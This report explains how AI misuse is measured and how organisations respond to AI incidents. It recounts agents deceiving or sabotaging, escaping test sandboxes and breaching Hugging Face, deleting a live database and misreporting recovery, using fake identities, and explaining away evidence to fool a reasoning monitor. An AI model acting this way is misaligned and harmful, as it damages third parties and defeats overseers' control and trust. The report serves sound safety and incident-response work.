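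A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. While the developer hosts the model, it can withdraw it, retrain it or add a filter overnight. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy, remove its refusals and run it without monitoring. The developer can still prepare in stages by first offering the model through its own servers and watching how people use it. But that period tests the model with the developer's safeguards in place, and people who download the weights can leave those safeguards out. Before publication, the developer therefore needs evidence about what the model can do after a capable person has tried to remove every restriction.

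## Measuring misuse and harm in actual use

Testers can send the invoice assistant a hundred fake invoices and count how many it pays. They cannot find out how many fake invoices criminals will send once the assistant is in use, or what each wrong payment will cost. The expected yearly loss depends on all three:

$$\text{expected loss} = n \times a \times s \times L$$

Here *n* is the number of invoices a year, *a* the share that are fraudulent, *s* the share of frauds that get past every control, and *L* the average loss from one that succeeds. Tests before release estimate only *s*. With 1,560 invoices a year, an average loss of €4,200 and the same test result of *s* = 5%, the company should expect to lose about €3,300 a year if 1% of its invoices are fraudulent, but about €330 if 0.1% are.

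The developer of a general-purpose model knows even less in advance, because people use the model in ways that nobody planned for. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a Russian-run propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. The operator used Claude to write scripts, draft staff contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president, and recommend which employees to fire. A tester looking for propaganda would probably not have thought to check for personnel work.

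### Models that suspect a test

Estimates of *s* have also become less reliable, because models now often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in actual use. The remaining 4% of cases are too few to help much. In a test of 500 cases, only 20 would be free of stated suspicion, and finding no failures in 20 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Even in those cases, a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

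A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory where a research agent had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 runs it wrote that the situation might be a test, and it sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those, compared with 4 of the other 8. There were too few runs for that difference to be meaningful. Suspicion can also be dangerous in real use, as in the 2026 evaluation incidents, when Claude models explained away evidence that their targets were real.

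Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that produce failures and refined this one against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure of 11 in 20 therefore shows that the failure is possible and recurs in that situation, but it does not estimate how often Gemini sabotages real projects. Evidence from actual use is also needed to learn how often real laboratories create such a situation.

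### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what developers know about misuse comes from investigating accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's leads come from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators then review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts. One lead can expose other parts of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed institute in Israel. The institute's website was full of copied academic work and included an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia.

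Outside tips also give a rough check on a developer's own detection. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its September report this way. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, reported the radio station, and OpenAI passed on a tip about suspected repeat offenders in Kenya.

Investigators can read only a small part of all traffic, but privacy-preserving analysis covers much more. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, has a model summarise each conversation without identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and staff see descriptions only of groups large enough to hide any individual. In one case this revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. The minimum group size protects users' privacy, but it also hides a lone offender whose conversations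 resemble nobody else's.

Threat reports publish selected cases. Anthropic says the cases in its reports are the most notable and novel it found and are not typical misuse, so they are better for learning about methods than for estimating how often misuse occurs.

Public incident databases depend on press coverage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with AI-written summaries and labels. One entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, covers the evaluation incidents. It lists the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", although the models were carrying out attacks they had been told were simulated. It also attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments, whereas Anthropic later judged the models' own conduct misaligned. Such entries help people find precedents, but anyone who counts incidents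 by cause should read the underlying articles first.

### Twenty dating apps

One case in Anthropic's report shows how a large operation can look harmless in each conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play the AI personas behind about three-quarters of the profiles, while advertising the service as fully human. The other profiles belonged to paid workers, who made the video calls and social media connections that convinced users the app was real.

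During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 94 per person. Users bought coins in the app to pay for more matches and messages. Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress, and the personas continued as before.

The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app. No single exchange showed the deception or the payments, so a filter that examined one exchange at a time had little to detect. The studio also bought access through resellers that rotated accounts, and used other companies' models to edit pictures and suggest replies to the paid workers.

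Anthropic does not report when the network started, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. Detection came after 25,000 people were already in conversation with the network. Anthropic could count messages and personas, but its report gives no figure for the money users lost.

"Early" can also mean different things. Anthropic reports that it disrupted a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites early, before the network could build a real audience. By then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles. The agency created most of the accompanying social media accounts in June and July 2025, and the report covers operations disrupted from December onwards, so the network had probably been running for at least four months.

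### A think tank's reports to its superior

OpenAI saw almost the opposite side of a Russian operation that it calls "Dark Clark". OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a supposed research platform aimed at Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material.

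There may have been little such material to find. Much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). A search for AI-written propaganda would have missed most of the operation.

The internal reports gave OpenAI an unusual look at the operators' plans, but people reporting to a superior have reason to exaggerate their success. According to one report, the operators had used a fake official email address in May 2026. If that is true, the operation was active at least four months before OpenAI described it publicly. OpenAI placed the operation in the fifth of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign has spread. OpenAI had never before disrupted a campaign at that level.

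A developer cannot make such a rating from its own logs. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation is live, and then relies on public research and data from other platforms. Social media companies, by contrast, usually encounter a campaign only when its posts are already circulating.

### What 30 detections imply

Suppose the invoice company's monitor raises 30 alerts in a week about tasks in which the assistant did something out of bounds. Reviewers confirm all of them. If the monitor catches 60% of such tasks, the real number is probably about 50. In general, with *D* alerts, a share *q* of them correct and a catch rate *c*, the estimate is

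$$\hat N = \frac{D\,q}{c} = \frac{30 \times 1}{0.6} = 50$$

If reviewers had confirmed only 24 of the 30 alerts, the estimate would be 40.

The 60% catch rate is itself an estimate. If the company planted 100 bad tasks and the monitor caught 60, the true catch rate could plausibly lie between 50% and 69%, so 30 detections would suggest between 43 and 60 real cases. Chance also affects how many cases the monitor catches in a particular week. Even if the catch rate were exactly 60%, 30 detections would be compatible with about 40 to 63 real cases.

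A larger problem is that planted cases may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. When Anthropic reported a 7% miss rate for auto mode on synthetic attacks, it warned readers not to treat this as the miss rate on real traffic. When AISI measured how often models cheated in its evaluations, it estimated its monitor's miss rate on examples that people had identified by hand, and presented the number of detected attempts as a lower bound.

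An average catch rate can also give a false picture of who the offenders are. If a monitor catches 90% of 30 crude frauds and 10% of 30 skilful ones, it detects 27 crude frauds and 3 skilful ones. Crude frauds then make up 90% of detections but only half of all frauds.

A second, independent source of reports gives another estimate of the total. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They mark a first catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. Say employees reported 10 bad tasks that week without seeing the monitor's alerts, and the monitor had flagged 6 of them. That again suggests a catch rate of 60% and a total of 50, but with only 10 reports the total could be anywhere from about 36 to 96. The estimate is also likely to be too low, because the monitor and the employees both tend to find the obvious cases, which makes the overlap larger than it would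 be if the two were independent.

### Fifty out of how many?

Fifty bad tasks in a week of 10,000 tasks is one in 200. If the company doubles the assistant's workload and again finds about 50, the rate has about halved. The right denominator depends on what the company wants to measure: bad tasks per 10,000 for the assistant's reliability, or euros lost per million paid for the cost of its errors.

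Published counts of misuse often have no denominator. In a study of attackers' techniques, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose them from a larger group of banned accounts because it knew enough about each to assess the attacker's methods. The study can therefore describe the methods of well-documented attackers, but not the share of customers who are attackers. If next year's study covered twice as many accounts, the cause could be more attackers, more customers, better detection or better records.

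A count is more useful when the search covers a clearly defined group and period. For its September report, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial. It found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This result provides little information about other users, but a later search of the same group over the same length of time could be compared with it.

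### Serious harm in 6.3% and 2.4% of flagged sessions

A percentage can mislead if it is calculated from a selected group. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe the harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database.

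Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those in which users approved actions themselves contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, so it is unlikely to depend on the company's threshold for "serious".

These figures do not show that manual approval leads to 2.6 times as much harm across all sessions. That would follow only if the system flagged the same share of sessions in both groups and missed equally little in each. The flagging rates in this table are invented to show how the result could reverse:

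| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions flagged (invented) | 1% | 3% |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Such sessions found per 100,000 | 63 | 72 |

The flagging rates could differ for several reasons. If auto mode blocking an action is enough to flag a session, many flagged auto mode sessions will be ones in which nothing harmful happened. Auto mode sessions also tend to run longer, which gives them more chances to be flagged. Users who choose one mode may also do riskier work than users who choose the other.

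Harm in sessions that nobody flagged is missing as well. If the system flags a share *f* of sessions, and harm occurs in a share $h_1$ of those and $h_0$ of the rest, the overall rate is

$$f\,h_1 + (1-f)\,h_0$$

With *f* at 1% and $h_1$ at 6.3%, flagged sessions add 0.063 percentage points to the overall rate of serious harm. If only one in 2,000 unflagged sessions contained serious harm, unflagged sessions would add another 0.05 points, or 44% of the total. To estimate $h_0$, the rate among unflagged sessions, a developer has to grade a random sample of several thousand of them in each mode.

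Anthropic's result is still evidence in favour of auto mode, and it agrees with the company's experiment on paid testers. But the result alone does not establish how large auto mode's advantage is, or even whether it has one.

### Waymo's 270 million miles

A stronger measurement needs a record of how much a system was used and a baseline to compare it with, as in road traffic. In an analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo found that its driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026.

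Waymo knows its exposure almost exactly, because its cars record every mile. An injury crash is fairly well defined, and American companies that operate driverless cars must report such crashes to the federal government. People have driven on the same streets for decades, which provides a baseline.

Chance has little effect on this estimate because it covers so many miles. If comparable human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, a round figure for illustration, they would have 1,080 over 270 million miles. An 82% reduction would leave about 194, and random variation in a count of that size would shift the reduction only within a range of about 80% to 85%.

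Uncertainty about the human baseline matters more. US government researchers have estimated that about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo's published method raises the human crash figure to allow for this. This is the same correction as dividing 30 detections by a 60% catch rate. Without it, the 1,080 human crashes in the example would fall to about 730, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 73%. The conclusion would still hold if the correction were far off, which is a good reason to trust the result even though Waymo did the analysis itself.

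The data are much weaker on deaths. The average US rate is somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be expected over 270 million miles. With so few expected, even a record of zero deaths could be partly luck.

There is no agreed unit for measuring how much an AI agent is used, as there is with miles driven for cars. A task can last ten seconds or ten hours, and a tool call can open a file or empty an account. Most organisations are also not required to report an agent's mistakes. Human baselines are scarce because few companies know how often their staff delete the wrong file or email the wrong client.

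The invoice company can create a small baseline by counting the wrong payments its clerks made over two years. It then has to compare the assistant with the clerks on similar invoices. If the assistant handles the tidy PDFs and passes photographs of crumpled invoices to a clerk, it will have the better record even if it is no better at the job.

### Misuse that leaves the developer's view

Some misuse remains hidden because it looks like a legitimate customer's activity. Anthropic reports that one group of extortionists stole a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A second attacker, who targeted European political parties, ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys.

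Enforcement can also push misuse out of sight. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system better. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and such work can also help with vaccines. The request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access from countries where Anthropic offers no service. It sent its traffic through an arrangement under which the content was not retained.

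Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developer then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models, and wrote an automatic test that failed if any of those questions reached Claude. Anthropic's classifier would now block fewer of the platform's requests, which would look like an improvement on a chart of blocked requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly observes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so one AI company's records can show only a fragment of a campaign or nothing.

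A model that runs on the user's own computers sends no records to the developer. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform uses a locally installed model to produce dossiers on people. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped further help with the design but had no effect on the platform. How people use such models becomes known only through victims, leaks or outside investigators.

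Counts of misuse also leave out harms that have not happened yet. Anthropic's September report contains no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities. This is encouraging, but Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for at most three months when the reporting period ended, and it carried the strictest filters of any Claude model. A skilled group that was still learning to get past those filters would not appear in the report. Simulations like those of Lynch and colleagues can reveal dangers before anyone is hurt, but they cannot show how often to expect them.

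## Responding to an incident

A supplier phones the invoice company to ask why three bills are still unpaid. The ledger shows that the assistant paid all three, €12,600 in total, but an attacker had changed the account number in the supplier's record. The company has to stop further payments, recover what money it can, and find out whether other suppliers' records were changed too. Security staff call this work *incident response*, and it goes much better if the company has already decided who does what.

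### Ten steps in order

| Step | At the invoice company | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | A clerk records the supplier's call and the time | Filing it as a routine payment query |
| 2. Judge severity | The finance manager works out what else the assistant could pay today | Counting only the money already gone |
| 3. Stop the session | The harness pauses every task that can make payments | Asking the agent to stop |
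| 4. Revoke credentials | The bank and the mail system reject the assistant's tokens | Leaving a copied token valid |
| 5. Disable the tool or roll back | Clerks take over payments; if a new model caused the problem, the old one returns with its old permissions | Restoring the model alone |
| 6. Preserve logs | An engineer copies trajectories, emails and payment records to storage the assistant cannot reach | Rebuilding the system first |
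| 7. Search past logs | Staff look for the same account number, then for every recent change of bank details | Searching only for an exact match |
| 8. Repair | The company corrects the record, tries to recall the money and pays the supplier | Restoring a backup made after the attacker's change |
| 9. Notify | It tells the supplier, the bank, the insurer and, where the law requires it, an authority | Waiting for a complete explanation |
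| 10. Turn the failure into a test | Engineers add the case and several variations to the tests for the next version | Testing only the exact case |

Stopping the session is not enough, because a program the agent started may keep running and a token it copied may still work elsewhere. Engineers should collect evidence before making repairs, because if they rebuild a server first, the company may never find out what happened on the old one. Pausing a session with its state intact prevents the agent from doing more harm and lets investigators read what it was doing.

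Some steps should overlap. The company should call its bank within minutes, before it can explain what happened, because the bank is most likely to recover a transfer while the money is still in the receiving account.

Whoever judges an incident's severity will rarely have enough information to be sure, and a manager who waits to be sure will usually wait too long. Suppose pausing the assistant for an hour costs €60 in clerks' time, and in that hour it could send €10,000 to the wrong account. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fraud is above 0.6%.

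### What has to exist beforehand

The assistant needs an owner who can stop it without asking anyone, and a deputy with the same authority for nights and holidays. Otherwise, staff will spend the first hour of an incident looking for someone senior enough to interrupt the payments.

The off switch has to work without the agent's cooperation, unlike the commands that Summer Yue typed to her email agent. A useful test triggers the switch in the middle of a realistic task, while helper programs are running, then checks that no order reached the payment system afterwards.

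The agent should also be able to end a task itself. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes a test in January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target. The model tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the setup prevented it. The model carried on and broke into a real organisation's system. The session ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

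Backups help only if the company keeps them for longer than a problem can go unnoticed. Suppose the assistant starts corrupting supplier records today, someone notices *T* days later, and the company keeps each nightly backup for *R* days. A clean copy still exists only if

$$R \ge T$$

With 30 days of backups, the company can repair an error it finds after three weeks, but not one it finds after ten weeks. Logs, too, are useful only if the company still has them when it discovers the problem. Anthropic was able to discover the January intrusion in August only because it still had the transcripts. The company should also practise restoring backups, since otherwise it won't discover that a copy is incomplete until it needs it.

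### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

Lemkin reported that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible. He tried one, and it restored the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the records by hand. An agent that has just caused an incident is an unreliable source on what it did and what people can still repair, so responders should check the systems directly.

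Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. It also planned a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them.

This was close to the best case for incident response. The person affected was using the agent at the time, the damage stayed within his own project, and a backup survived. The evaluation incidents of 2026 had none of these advantages. The models were running in large batches of automated tests, and the systems they harmed belonged to people who did not know about the tests.

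### OpenAI's two weeks between alert and breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report give the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a shared software service as a message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
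| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of that service |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a cyber evaluation and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders take the service offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and build a new message board |
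| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the two events, tells Hugging Face and informs the public |

Detection worked reasonably well in June, since the alert came a day after the agents had gained administrator control, but the staff on call misjudged how serious the incident was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that they had found the message board and still decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Stopping it at any time in the next two weeks would have prevented the breach.

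Anthropic found that its reviewers had made a similar mistake with warnings about flawed training tasks. They had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer.

OpenAI followed most of the procedure when it responded on 5 July, and it told the software's maker about the flaw a day later. But it restarted the evaluations before the leaders responsible for the response understood what the agents had been doing. According to OpenAI, these leaders did not know about the message board or why it mattered, although a team had seen signs of it in May and responders had identified it in June. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Restarting therefore needs its own approval, from someone who can explain how the agents got out and has evidence that similar routes are closed.

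OpenAI's new response plan sets clearer rules on when to escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the doubts of 27 June would have led to a pause.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, an average of at least 200 every half hour. In the long term, OpenAI aims to have software shut down the most severe cases automatically.

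OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning did not cover these evaluations. The company calculates that its current monitors, had they been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI knew about the incident when it improved the monitors' detection of such behaviour.

Afterwards, OpenAI (2026) deactivated the internal research model that had driven most of the activity, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It also warned other services on which the agents had used exposed credentials. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had used them to access four accounts on four services. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems when OpenAI contacted it. The agents had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some private evaluation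 data ended up in a public dataset.

### Anthropic's search and the missing batch

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a fast response once the search began. On 23 July the company started reviewing 141,006 test runs, found signs of internet access and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three intrusions. It notified its testing partner and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, and published an account on 30 July.

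The earliest of these intrusions dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything either. One model had taken a company's credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model had also deleted records.

The malicious package described earlier was public for roughly an hour before the repository's automatic security checks removed it. The removal prevented new installations but could not help the 15 systems that had already run the code. Anthropic still had to notify the security vendor whose credentials the model had used.

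The first search also missed a batch of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs so that it could publish quickly, and the agent overlooked these. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation group that Anthropic had asked to investigate. The batch included the January intrusion, in which the model had changed account settings and read one person's private information.

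Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million for Claude to read more closely. At one minute each, a person would have needed more than 75 working years to read them.

The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding known cases is a useful check, but four are too few to show that a search is thorough. If it catches each incident with probability *r*, it finds all four with probability $r^4$, so the value of *r* at which this would happen only 5% of the time is

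$$r = 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47$$

So a search that misses half of all incidents could still have passed. Anthropic also knew what the four cases looked like when it designed the search, so they were easier to find than unfamiliar ones would be.

In August, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It also paused riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. A new classifier now checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported at the end of August that most of the training had resumed, while some high-risk tasks were still waiting for review or better monitoring.

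### An explanation that lasted six weeks

On 30 July, Anthropic described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By its account, the models were wrong about their surroundings because they had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped its attack when it identified the target as real.

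Both conclusions changed on 9 September. Anthropic's investigators had used *resampling*, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a recorded session, sometimes after changing the evidence it sees. When they made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its environment was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they reran the newest model from its own session, it continued the attack in most cases, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

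Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. This correction affects the remedy, since fixing the prompt and the open network would be enough if they were the whole problem, but a model that explains away evidence of harm also needs different training. Such a model could cause trouble even where the network settings are correct.

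The early account was still worth publishing because the affected organisations and other developers needed the facts. An organisation can report what happened within days and mark its explanation as provisional. Resampling also requires a complete log and a working copy of the model, which is a good reason to store a model securely after an incident rather than delete it.

### Turning the failures into tests

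Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations. In one, a cyber exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might take them less often in a real environment, but Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation.

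Anthropic also ran its controls on the recorded incidents. The live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably, and the cyber filters used on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main intrusions. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three. A newer monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the session missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Without this test, Anthropic might have counted that monitor as protection against a repeat.

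OpenAI's investigation found that the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. The agents had no safe way to report that a task was impossible, so some kept looking for answers elsewhere. OpenAI is now training models to recognise broken tasks and stop.

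OpenAI also built a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure in this evaluation. The attack rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and harness that ChatGPT customers use, but the test is modelled on one known incident.

### An hour at AISI and 72 days in Philadelphia

AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that AISI ran 122 times on several models, with internet access deliberately open and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it.

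On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The behaviour had started on 25 July, so detection took up to three days. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had approached. AISI has found no resulting harm.

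Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures do not give a reliable rate for either model because the runs influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. Responders who stop one session may therefore leave behind material that restarts the problem in another.

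Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On 18 July, on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model filled in the police tip form as a witness who might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Of the cases from July, this one took the longest to find.

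An Anthropic AI model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police, and nobody noticed for 72 days. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the notification email went to a spam folder, and Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. The police did not investigate the tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that US authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident.

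Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. A list of forbidden actions will always have such gaps. A rule that allowed only reading would have been safer for a test on strangers' websites.

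The search that followed found that Claude had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic judged that all these actions had minimal real-world effect, and it notified each government agency involved. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the company also turned off live internet access for its internal tests and intends to keep it off until it has confirmed that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

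### What stopping the agent could not undo

| Incident | Time to detect | Time to contain | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Short, with the user present | Deletion already complete; rollback restored the data | Lost working time |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 days after the first compromise of Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping runs the same day | Copies of private code and data |
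| Anthropic's first three intrusions | Up to about 3 months | Sessions already over | Exposed data and credentials; code that had run on 15 systems |
| Anthropic's January intrusion | About 7 months | Session already over | Private information the model had read |
| AISI | Up to 3 days | About 1 hour | Messages that real people had received |
| False police tip | 72 days | Session already over | A false statement in police records |

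In four of these six cases, the agent had finished before anyone looked, so a faster off switch would have made no difference. Earlier detection could still have helped the affected organisations, because they would have changed their passwords months sooner. In the other two cases, stopping the agents prevented further actions.

Outsiders did much of the work of containing these incidents. The package repository removed the malicious code, Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion on its own servers, and an open-source maintainer rejected the code in AISI's case. A spam filter caught the police tip, so it did no known damage. An organisation that runs agents cannot count on outsiders being as careful next time.

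Response starts after some harm has happened, and revoking an agent's access does not bring back what it has sent. The available remedies depend on what that was. The company can replace a leaked password, which makes the stolen copy useless, but it cannot make a leaked contract unreadable. The bank can ask for a wrong payment back, but the request will probably fail if the thief has already moved the money. When the invoice company decides which actions need a limit or a delay, it should start with those that have no later remedy.

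### Who must be told, and when

The invoice company's most urgent legal duty probably comes from data protection law. If the assistant leaks personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives the company 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell the authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The newer rules on AI incidents mainly concern the companies that develop models or sell AI systems:

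| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | 15 days for serious harm; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Voluntary code, but the AI Act's own duty to report "without undue delay" has applied since August 2025 |
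| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, to a suitable authority | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, which is useful because investigators may change their explanation of the incident. It also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect later analysis of the cause. This gives some legal force to the rule about preserving evidence before repair.

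The laws differ most in what they count as an incident. Under California's law, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. None of the 2026 evaluation incidents is known to have injured anyone, so most of them probably didn't count under California's law. The European code covers more, because a serious cyberattack counts even if nobody is hurt. It is less clear whether the code applies to a research model that the developer never intends to sell.

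On 9 October, the day Anthropic disclosed the police tip, the US government announced that it would require AI companies to report security incidents involving their models, notify those affected and fix the problem (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The White House's AI task force called this a national security obligation, but according to Aydogan (2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*), it did not specify any penalties or means of enforcement in its statement. A week later, the task force warned that it would not tolerate companies failing to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has since urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents (Emergent, *White House Eases AI Liability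 to Boost Incident Reporting*).

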